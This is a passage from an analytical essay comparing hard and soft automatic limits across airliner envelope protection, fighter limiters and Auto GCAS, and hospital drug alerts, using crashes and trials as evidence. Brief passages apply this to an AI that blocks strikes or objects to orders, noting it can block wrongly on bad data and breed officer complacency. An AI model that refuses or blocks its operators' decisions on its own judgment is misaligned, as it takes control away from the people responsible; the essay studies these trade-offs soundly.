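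Airbus also added two software checks. The first looks for blocked sensors, including several that have frozen at consistent values. The second, which Airbus calls a "watchdog", does not depend on whether the sensors agree. It compares the protection's activation with an independent measurement of the aircraft's motion, and disables the protection if the two are inconsistent. The watchdog works only at high speed, where the aircraft is further from a low-speed stall and an unnecessary dive is more likely to be the greater danger. It replaces the switch-off procedure, which pilots had misused. Crews must no longer use that procedure once their airline has installed the changes.

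### False activations against prevented accidents

A hard limit is only as good as its measurements, because a person who can see that it is wrong cannot correct it. A soft limit also needs good measurements, but the pilot can check them against other evidence, as the captain of Qantas 72 did with his standby instruments. An AI would be applying its rule correctly if it blocked a strike because its data wrongly placed a family in an empty building, or if it permitted a strike because its data missed a family who were inside.

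The reply is that such failures are very rare and must be weighed against the accidents the protections prevent. Airbus counted two false activations of its angle-of-attack protection in 31 years of fly-by-wire airliners. That count starts in 2012 and leaves out Qantas 72, presumably because Airbus was counting only blocked sensors. Adding Qantas 72 brings the total to three, with no deaths.

On the other side stands the count that Niedermeier and Lambregts cite, in which none of the 27 stall accidents involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. How impressive the zero is depends on how much of the flying those aircraft did. If their share was f and they were no safer than the rest, the expected number of their stall accidents would be:

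27 × f / (1 − f)

If the share is one tenth, the expected number is 3, and the chance of seeing none by luck is about 5 per cent. If the share is one fifth, the expected number is 6.75, and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. So the protections probably prevented some stalls, and preventing a few could easily outweigh the harm from the three known false activations.

The best direct comparison of accident rates is still Airbus's, which shows an 89 per cent fall in loss-of-control accidents from one generation of aircraft to the next. The true effect of envelope protection is probably smaller, because newer aircraft also have more reliable engines and better displays, and tend to fly for richer airlines with better training. Airbus (2025) lists automatic flight as a separate barrier against loss of control on the same generation of aircraft, so limits on the pilot can't account for the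 whole fall. Fatal accidents are also so few that one or two crashes can change the rate noticeably.

How a study groups aircraft can also bias its result. The 737 MAX has no fly-by-wire envelope protection of the kind found on the 777 or the A320, so a simple comparison would class it as unprotected. The 346 deaths caused by MCAS, an automatic function, would then count as evidence for automatic protection. A fair comparison would count deaths caused by automatic functions separately. I know of no published rate that does this and also separates hard limits from soft ones.

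## Accidents after pilots relied on a protection that was not there

Bad sensor data can also switch a protection off, leaving the crew to stay within a limit that the aircraft normally enforces. Three accidents between 2008 and 2013 followed the loss of an automatic function that crews were used to having. The evidence that the pilots were relying on that function is much stronger for two of the accidents than for the third, which is the most famous.

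### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. The sequence that follows comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

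At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had barely slowed. The computers rejected all three sources of air data and switched to a form of alternate law without angle-of-attack protection.

The aircraft was still flying normally and would have stayed almost level with only small corrections in roll. The co-pilot moved his stick left and right, nearly as far as it would go, and also pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the climb rate later reached 7,000 feet per minute. At that altitude an airliner can climb that fast only by losing speed.

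His colleague called out the lost speeds and the change to alternate law about 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He then noticed the climb and repeatedly told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 02:10:36 the left display showed the correct speed again, now 223 knots.

The stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, came on again at 02:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall, while the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and left it there. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute. Its angle of attack was above 40 degrees; the *FDR Chronology*, a table of recorder data, shows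 about 3 degrees just before the emergency. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

The stall warning made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. If the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling back, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

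### What the pilot believed

The BEA thought the pilot might not have fully grasped the change of control law and "may therefore have embraced the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". It did not establish that he believed this, though popular accounts often use the belief to explain the accident. Nothing on the voice recording confirms it, because neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or the buffeting.

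There is more direct evidence that the pilot feared flying too fast. About 50 seconds after the continuous warning began, the pilot said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and then tried to extend the speed brakes. The system display had shown a maximum speed but no minimum. Pilots had also learned to associate buffeting with overspeed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

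The flight director may also have misled him. It is a pair of green bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Investigators thought he was probably following them. The bars may also have led him towards a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, which he would have known from the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off.

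None of these explanations accounts for everything he did. Full thrust is a sensible response to a stall warning, while idle thrust is a response to overspeed, and he tried both within a minute. He was more likely confused than acting on a single false belief.

The evidence is better that the aircraft's design and the crew's training depended on the protection. Airbus had relied on the protections to make up for its control law's lack of speed stability. In this form of alternate law the protections were gone, but the pilot still did not have to pull harder as the aircraft slowed, so he could not tell from the stick that a stall was coming. The BEA thought this could have contributed to his failure to recognise the stall.

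The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises that emphasised how the protections work in normal law. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but reading them does little to prepare a pilot for a stall warning at night with no reliable airspeed. Other crews had also discounted the warning. In the earlier cases of lost airspeed that the BEA studied, almost every crew that heard it found it surprising and irrelevant.

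### XL Airways 888T

Six months earlier, another crew had more clearly relied on the same protection. On 27 November 2008, two XL Airways Germany pilots took off from Perpignan with five other people aboard an A320 that the airline was about to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The flight was a check required for the return, and it included a test of the angle-of-attack protections.

Three days before the accident, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got inside and froze during the cruise. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. The computers therefore kept reading a safe angle however far the nose rose, and the protection could not activate. On a Lufthansa A321 six years later, frozen sensors instead made the protection activate when it should not have.

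In its programme for this check, Airbus set a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and told crews to review beforehand the speeds at which each protection should engage, and to decide how they would stop the test if one did not. The captain was an A320 instructor and examiner with more than 12,000 hours, but he had no training in check flights. Air traffic control had earlier refused the manoeuvres he asked for, and he was fitting the remaining items into the approach. He started the test at about 4,000 feet without reviewing the protection speeds.

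He reduced thrust and pulled the stick all the way back. In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) write that the crew "somewhat passively, waited for the protections to trigger". The speed had fallen to 99 knots when the third sensor, which was still working, set off the stall warning.

The captain then did much of what pilots learn to do, adding full thrust and pushing the nose down. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and a change to direct law now stopped the trim from moving it back. The crew received a message to trim by hand, but the captain did not do so. With the engines at full power, the nose rose past 50 degrees even though he was holding the stick fully forward. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

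David and Sartorius say the crew were demonstrating the protections rather than checking them. A check has to allow for the possibility that the protections don't work. According to the official finding, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew ignored the speeds in their programme and so did not stop before the stall. The displayed limit speeds were also wrong because they came from the same frozen sensors, but the speeds in the programme did not depend on any sensor.

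### Asiana 214

Soft limits, such as those on the Boeing 777, can also encourage this kind of reliance. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines 777 with 307 people aboard was making a visual approach to San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, expected the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a selected speed, to control his airspeed.

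The 777 was too high, and the pilot tried to descend faster by selecting a mode that instead began a climb towards a higher altitude already set in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This combination put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The 777 has a function that activates an inactive autothrottle when the speed gets too low, but it does not work in HOLD.

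The Asiana aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, well below its target speed of 137. The crew began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late to avoid the sea wall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. The NTSB found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control because he misunderstood how the modes interacted. It attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Asiana's policy had encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they had little practice flying by hand.

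This pilot had full authority over the thrust levers throughout, but he did not notice in time that he needed to add thrust. Leaving the decision to the operator, as a soft limit does, helps only if the operator is paying attention.

### Complacency and bias in experiments

Automation complacency occurs when operators check less because they trust an automatic system to catch errors. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at other evidence. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow the system's bad advice. In alert fatigue, by contrast, people come to dismiss the system's alerts.

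*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Volunteers tracked a target, managed fuel and watched gauges at the same time. An automatic system handled most gauge faults, and the volunteers had to catch those it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the other. The constant group caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults, and the alternating group caught about 82 per cent. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the faults whether the reliability was constant or alternating.

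People therefore monitored the machine less carefully when it behaved consistently, but only when other work competed for their attention. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied the system's reliability and found that people monitored it less well as it became more reliable. Consistent automation and competing work are both normal in an airliner and would be normal in a busy headquarters.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, separated the two kinds of error. They gave half of 80 students an automated aid in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to announce an event, 59 per cent of responses were correct, compared with 97 per cent among students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had gauges they knew were accurate. Students are not pilots, but Parasuraman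 and Manzey (2010), reviewing this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found both effects in experts as well as novices.

Recent studies of AI decision aids have found a similar problem. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a large language model. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group's accuracy was about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the group given sound advice. All the doctors were free to reject the advice and had completed a course on using AI that covered how to assess its output critically.

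An AI that objects to unlawful orders can lead officers to make errors of omission. An officer who has seen it object before may assume an order is lawful because the AI has not objected, when it may simply lack the relevant fact.

### Lost practice, and how much it costs

Operators can become complacent within an hour, but losing skill takes longer. A working protection keeps operators out of the situations where they would learn to judge the limit, so they are least prepared on the rare occasions when it fails. The BEA observed that after basic training, a pilot is unlikely to encounter an approach to stall more than a few times in a career.

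The clearest recent evidence on how well people perform when an aid is off comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help find polyps. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

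In aviation, skill loss seems to affect judgement more than manual control. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator. The pilots' basic instrument flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognising failed instruments. Air France 447 fits this pattern only partly, since the pilot's handling was also poor.

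None of this means that a better protection makes an aircraft more dangerous overall. Suppose operators approach a limit N times, the protection fails in a fraction q of those cases, and they miss the failure in a fraction m. Then:

uncaught failures = N × q × m

Complacency raises m, the share of failures that operators miss. If m rose from 18 to 67 per cent, the difference found in the 1993 experiment, the protection would have to fail less than about a quarter as often for operators to miss fewer failures overall. Because m cannot exceed 1, a protection that failed a tenth as often would meet that test even if operators missed every failure. N is the larger worry. The XL Airways crew flew to the edge of a stall at 4,000 feet only because they expected a protection to stop them.

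### Training and displays

Training can help pilots handle these emergencies, but the usual kind helps less when an emergency is unexpected. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies in a simulator, including a stall. The pilots did well when each emergency was presented as in their regular training, but were slower and less consistent when it was unexpected. The BEA similarly criticised Air France's exercises because crews knew roughly what was coming.

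Training can include surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) taught one group of pilots to handle control problems in varied, unpredictable scenarios and another group in predictable ones. The first group did better in a later surprise test. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had only 20 pilots and tested them in a simulator.

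Letting people see the system fail also helps, up to a point. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses from an automated aid checked its later advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that it could be wrong. But some members of both groups still followed the aid when it later gave a false diagnosis, and more checking helps little if people discount what they find.

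Displays can reduce how much an operator has to remember. The Air France crew received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed data, and they had no instrument showing the angle of attack. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring such an instrument, and it questioned whether the flight director bars should reappear without crew action. But a small label is not enough. The Asiana cockpit displayed the word HOLD, and the pilots did not act on it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 pilots in a 747 simulator and found that they often failed to look at mode labels after the mode changed automatically.

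Signals that do not compete for visual attention seem to work better. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter tested a vibration on the wrist that told pilots of an unexpected mode change. Pilots who had only the visual display noticed about 83 per cent of the changes, while those with the vibration noticed nearly all. Keeping such signals rare is difficult. In the Air France cockpit, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew never distinguished the stall warning from the other noise.

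## Fighter aircraft whose limits can be overridden

Fighter pilots have more reason than airline pilots to fly at the edge of what their aircraft can do, since a tighter turn can decide a dogfight. General Dynamics gave the F-16 hard limits and later added an emergency override, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 had limits that a pilot could exceed by pulling harder on the stick. The US Air Force has since fitted fighters with software that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, though the pilot can override it.

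### The F-16's limiter and the deep stall

General Dynamics designed the F-16 to be unstable in pitch. This makes it agile, but computers have to move the tail constantly to keep it under control. They also limit the angle of attack. Terry Lutz, who was a manager on the F-16 programme before he flew in the 1999 airliner tests, told the Flight Test Safety Workshop that the aircraft stopped resisting sideways swings of the nose at an angle of attack of about 29 degrees, so the team set the limit at about 25. A pilot can pull up to 9 g at angles of up to 15 degrees. Above that, the permitted load falls, reaching 1 g at the limit.

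The limiter worked only while the tail had enough power to enforce it. NASA (2023) explains that a fast roll tends to force the nose up, and that the tail has less power to push it down at low airspeed. A pilot who rolled quickly at the top of a steep climb could therefore exceed the limit without meaning to. The F-16 might then settle into a deep stall, in which it balances at a very high angle of attack and normal use of the controls can't bring the nose down.

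Phil Oestricher, a General Dynamics test pilot, described his first deep stall in the company's magazine, Code One (1986). The wings and fuselage were level, the heading was constant, and there was no buffet or noise. It looked like an ordinary cruise except that the airspeed was just under 100 knots and the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet every three seconds. He recovered with a parachute fitted to the tail for the tests. An ordinary F-16 had no such parachute, so its pilot would have had to eject.

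Rogers uses the F-16 as an example of designers failing to predict an emergency, but NASA's account shows that some engineers did predict it. Researchers at its Langley centre found the deep stall in wind-tunnel tests of a model of the prototype, reproduced it in a simulator and reported it to the company and the Air Force. Tests in other wind tunnels gave contradictory results, and most engineers concluded that the problem did not exist. The same thing happened with a model of the production aircraft. An override is therefore also useful when designers have been warned of a danger but decided that it isn't real.

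### How the manual pitch override works

In a deep stall, the F-16's computers detected an excessive angle of attack and tried to push the nose down. That is the right response to nearly any other stall, but in a deep stall the tail was too weak to lower the nose with a steady push. The pilot had to rock the aircraft out, first raising the nose and then pushing it down so that its momentum carried it past the point of balance. The limiter resisted the tail movement he needed to raise the nose.

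According to Lutz, the flight data showed that the nose had responded slightly when Oestricher moved the stick back and forth. The team added a manual pitch override switch, which gives the pilot direct control of the tail and lets him move it further. An F-16 pilot who fell into a deep stall during a check flight listed the emergency drill in Twin & Turbine (2022):

1. Release the stick.
2. Move the override switch and hold it there.
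3. Move the stick back and forth in time with the nose, so that each swing gets larger.
4. Eject at 10,000 feet if the aircraft is still out of control.

He was already falling through 13,000 feet. At the rate Oestricher described, he had about nine seconds to complete the drill.

Timing matters because a pilot who pulls or pushes at the wrong point in the swing works against the motion he is trying to build. Code One advised pilots to hold each full push or pull of the stick until the nose responded, or for a count of three, before reversing it. One well-timed cycle nearly always worked, although some configurations needed three or more. The pilot also had to release the switch once the nose pointed nearly straight down. Oestricher warned that holding it too long generally put the aircraft into the opposite deep stall, upside down if it had started upright.

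The override has not always worked. FlightGlobal reports later tests in which F-16s carried large uneven loads and pods beside the engine intake. The usual recovery procedure was inadequate, and crews twice had to use the tail parachute. The testers then developed a different procedure for upright spins, with the switch on and the stick centred.

General Dynamics also enlarged the horizontal tail by about 25 per cent, which NASA calls the ultimate fix. But the company kept the switch, and instructors could take operational pilots up to practise entering a deep stall and recovering from it. Code One reported that the training took about three hours of briefing and one flight. Airbus crews had no comparable practice with the switch-off procedure that some later misused.

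The F-16's override is narrower than the Boeing 777's because it is meant to recover an aircraft that has already exceeded the limit. The F-16 is therefore evidence that an air force accepted an emergency release from a hard limit, but not that it wanted pilots to exceed the limit in combat.

An F-16 carrying heavy weapons under its wings went out of control and crashed after it pitched up and rolled towards defending fighters. The designers then tightened the limits for such loads. Lutz explained that they added a switch with which the pilot selects the stricter set. The computers enforce whichever set the pilot has selected, so a heavily loaded aircraft flies without the stricter limits if the switch is set wrongly.

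### The MiG-29 and Su-27

The limiters on the MiG-29 and Su-27 resist when a pilot pulls towards too high an angle of attack, but he can override them by pulling harder. A 1990 editorial in *Flight International*, quoted by Rogers, described the Soviet approach as allowing higher limits while the aircraft became progressively harder to fly. Going past the limit lets the pilot briefly point the nose further round to aim at an opponent, but he risks losing speed or control.

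Mikoyan's chief test pilot, quoted in the editorial, said this approach took more effort but improved the combination of aircraft and pilot, and let the pilot use "his intellect and initiative to their fullest extent". He conceded that an air force might not prefer it. That is plausible, since an air force also has to train average pilots, who probably gain most from the consistency that Airbus claimed for hard limits.

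The F-16's instability does not fully explain why its designers chose hard limits. The basic Su-27 was neutral to slightly unstable in pitch and also had computers to control it, but pilots could override its limiter by applying enough force to the stick. The Su-27's best-known display manoeuvre, the Cobra, is weak evidence of how that limiter worked, because Sukhoi modified the control system and trained pilots in a simulator before Viktor Pugachev raised the angle of attack to as much as 110 degrees.

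The test pilot's opinion doesn't show that the Soviet design won more fights or lost fewer aircraft. Lutz recalled that the older F-4, which had no limiter like the F-16's, was crashing through loss of control about once every two months when he flew it operationally, while the F-16 has had an excellent record. This suggests that a limiter helps, though the F-4 also had awkward aerodynamics. As with the airliners, the comparison leaves open whether a soft limiter would have done as well.

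### Automatic recovery before a collision

An angle-of-attack limiter does not stop a pilot from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrated too long on a target. In those cases, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes software that predicts an aircraft's path from satellite positioning and altitude, then compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is likely, the software prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back once the path is safe.

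The latest moment at which the pull-up can still work depends on speed and dive angle. If the aircraft holds a constant speed v and load factor n while pulling out of a dive at angle γ, the height it loses is:

h = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

At 450 knots, a 5 g pull-out loses about 590 feet of altitude from a 30-degree dive and 2,100 feet from a 60-degree dive. In the steeper dive, the aircraft loses about another 660 feet for each second it spends rolling upright. A last-moment recovery can therefore begin thousands of feet up. Popular Science reports two cases over Nevada in which the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, after the pilots had lost consciousness.

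Shapiro gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities, even though the system was built for that purpose, and this ranking explains why the software acts so late. If preventing collisions came first, the designers could add safety by starting every pull-up earlier, but the system would then keep interrupting pilots who were diving at a target on purpose. Acting late avoids those interruptions but leaves less room for an error in the map or the measured altitude.

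When Auto GCAS prompts a conscious pilot, he can keep control by pulling up himself. Defence Blog says the system also has a pilot override. Unlike the resistance of a heavy control column, Auto GCAS protects a pilot who does nothing, including one who is unconscious.

### What the record of saves includes

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accidents involving disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without relating them to hours flown. According to Shapiro, Mapes added the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. He estimated that each dollar spent would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

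By the autumn of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and resembled real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Testers deliberately provoked these pull-ups, so the figure does not measure how often the system pulls up needlessly in ordinary flying.

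The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. The published counts have grown since:

| Source | Saves credited to the system |
|---|---|
| Shapiro, 2016 | 4 pilots |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, undated | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots |
| Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, undated | 12 F-16s and 13 pilots |
| EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s |

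The Air Force Research Laboratory says the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. The laboratory attributes three-quarters of F-16 deaths to flight into terrain and claims the technology can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents.

That claim is hard to check against the number of saves, which leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent. Some of the pilots counted as saved might also have recovered by themselves. In both Nevada cases, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and the count has already passed that. Either the forecast was cautious or the count includes some pilots who would have survived anyway.

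Even so, several of the cases are persuasive. In the case that opens Shapiro's article, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his aircraft fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover and expected him to hit the ground in less than four seconds. The software pulled the aircraft up, but the instructor only learned this when he watched the cockpit recording.

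### Why pilots could accept it

Fighter pilots value their control of the aircraft, but they have accepted a system that takes it away, partly because the system rarely acts. By 2016 the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s and had confirmed four saves, so most pilots who flew with it had never needed it.

How late the system acts matters more. Early in a dive, a pilot may have a good reason for pointing at the ground. By the time only an immediate 5 g pull will clear the terrain, he has almost no sensible alternative, and the software does roughly what he would do if he understood the danger. In the first save, the system acted at "the very last possible second" during a steep strafing attack, according to Air Force Magazine. The system then gives control back, whereas the 737 MAX's trim software could push the nose down repeatedly.

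Pilots also have to believe that the system is almost always right. The tests and the saves support that belief, but they don't show how often the system acts needlessly. A pilot who had been through several needless pull-ups close to the ground might well switch it off, even if it had saved many other pilots.

When Auto GCAS is right, it also does what the pilot wants, because he doesn't want to hit the ground. The systems on all these fighters protect the pilot and his aircraft. People below may also benefit, but only because the aircraft does not crash on them. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) mentions "innocent people on the ground" among those whose lives Auto GCAS saves. During the strafing attack, the software compared the aircraft's path with the terrain, regardless of whom the pilot was shooting at.

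## Drug alerts that can be dismissed and drug alerts that block the order

Unlike the F-16's limiter, which protects the pilot it restrains, a drug alert restrains a doctor to protect a patient, and the doctor may be sure that the order is right. Hospitals can also assign doctors at random to different kinds of alert and count what each group orders, an experiment that would be hard to run with airliners. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues ran two such experiments, one on an alert that doctors could dismiss and the other on an alert that came close to blocking the order.

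Both trials concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Its main danger is bleeding, and several common medicines increase that danger.

### An alert that demanded an answer

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders for warfarin together with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The hospitals' commercial software already displayed a passive alert, which gives information and lets the doctor carry on working. The team wrote a stronger version that the doctor had to answer. It asked for a "reason for override", according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on MedPath. The team randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of the two versions and ran the trial from August 2006 to December 2007.

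The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of the 464 customised alerts (25 per cent) and 154 of the 560 passive ones (28 per cent), so they reordered the drug about three-quarters of the time with either version.

The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering, which compares the odds under the stronger alert with those under the passive one, was 1.22. A value of 1 would mean no difference, so the stronger alert did slightly worse. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a considerable harm, but not with an effect as large as the one the same group later reported for a harder stop.

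Both groups saw an alert, so the trial tested only the effect of requiring doctors to respond. The passive alert may have prevented some orders by itself, but requiring a response had no measurable added benefit.

### A nearly hard stop

The group's other trial began in the same month at the same two hospitals, so many of the same doctors probably took part in both. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. In a press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called the interaction between them "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

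Under the hospitals' existing policy, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs to warn them of the risk of bleeding, but some continued to prescribe the drugs together. The control group kept this policy. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) report that the other group instead got a pop-up window stating that the software could not process the order and that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

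A clinician could get past the window by phoning the pharmacist instead of using the software, or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the pneumonia exemption for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine calls the design a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could still get the order through "by a deliberately inconvenient method". The 777's heavy control column works on the same principle.

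| | Painkiller trial | Antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Alert under test | Pop-up that asked for a reason | Block that a phone call or one exempt use released |
| What the control group had | Passive alert | Phone call from a pharmacist |
| Clinicians | 1,963 | 1,971 |
| Desired responses, alert under test | 25% of 464 | 57.2% of 194 |
| Desired responses, control group | 28% of 560 | 13.5% of 148 |
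| Adjusted odds ratio for an undesired response | 1.22 | 0.12 |

In the antibiotic trial, a desired response meant not reordering the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, the team counted the orders that would have set off the alert. The raw figures give almost the same odds ratio as the adjusted ones:

(83 / 111) / (128 / 20) ≈ 0.12

Here 83 and 128 are the undesired responses in the two groups, and 111 and 20 are the desired ones. The odds of reordering fell by 88 per cent, although Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians facing the hard stop were 88 per cent less likely to reorder. The share of alerts after which clinicians reordered fell by about half, from 86.5 to 42.8 per cent, which is still a very large effect for ordering software.

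The study included nearly 2,000 clinicians, but only 55 in the hard-stop group and 45 in the control group ever ordered the combination, so the result depends on about 100 of them. The confidence interval, from 0.045 to 0.33, is wide but excludes a small effect.

Doctors and pharmacists could speak by phone in both groups. In the control group, the pharmacist made the call, and the order stood unless the clinician changed it. Clinicians in the other group had to call the pharmacist themselves, and the patient did not get the drug until they did. Much of the effect may come from this change of default, since pharmacists' advice did not change most orders in the control group.

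The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

### Why the review board stopped the trial

Penn's institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve the university's experiments on people, at first objected to the antibiotic trial. The board was so sure the hard stop would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical. That group would get the hospitals' normal care, and Strom told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that the board was in effect calling that care unethical. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the investigators check every month for harm.

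The investigators planned to run the trial for seven months from 9 August 2006. The board ended it on 13 February 2007, about three and a half weeks early, after the monthly checks had turned up four cases in the hard-stop group:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient waited one day for warfarin.
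- One patient waited three days for warfarin.

The investigators reviewed the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Penn Medicine therefore said that nobody was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The two statements conflict only if harm requires a bad outcome. The board evidently thought that going without a necessary drug for three days is already serious for a patient, whether or not a clot follows.

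The board applied the same principles in both decisions. When it first considered the trial, it considered only the harm a patient could suffer from receiving both drugs, so as it saw things, the stop could only help. The monthly checks showed that patients could also be harmed by not receiving one of them. Of the 52 patients for whom the alert had fired, four, or about one in 13, had missed or waited for treatment. The board could weigh a fall in risky prescriptions against the harm to those four identifiable people, but it had no case in which the stop had demonstrably prevented a bleed.

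Ending the trial was a defensible choice for a committee whose first duty is to the patients in it, but that decision did not establish that the hard stop did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar say the balance is unclear.

Some of the delays may also have come from the alert's wording rather than from blocking the order itself. The alert listed the pharmacy's phone line for clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic, but its only instruction for those ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic was to stop the antibiotic. Phoning the pharmacist would have worked for them too, and two of the four delays concerned warfarin. In the case of the critically ill patient, the missing treatment was preventive, so it may have been the use that the alert exempted. If so, the clinician could have got the order through by typing the indication. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches were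 likewise of little use to a crew that did not connect them with its problem.

After the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the clinician. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs. Strom said the combination was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV.

### What the trial did not measure

The largest gap is that the trial counted orders but did not compare how many patients in each group bled, which is the harm that keeping the two drugs apart is meant to prevent. Strom and Schinnar write that somebody would have to review the records of the patients who did receive both drugs. Without that review, nobody can say how many bleeds the stop prevented for each delay it caused.

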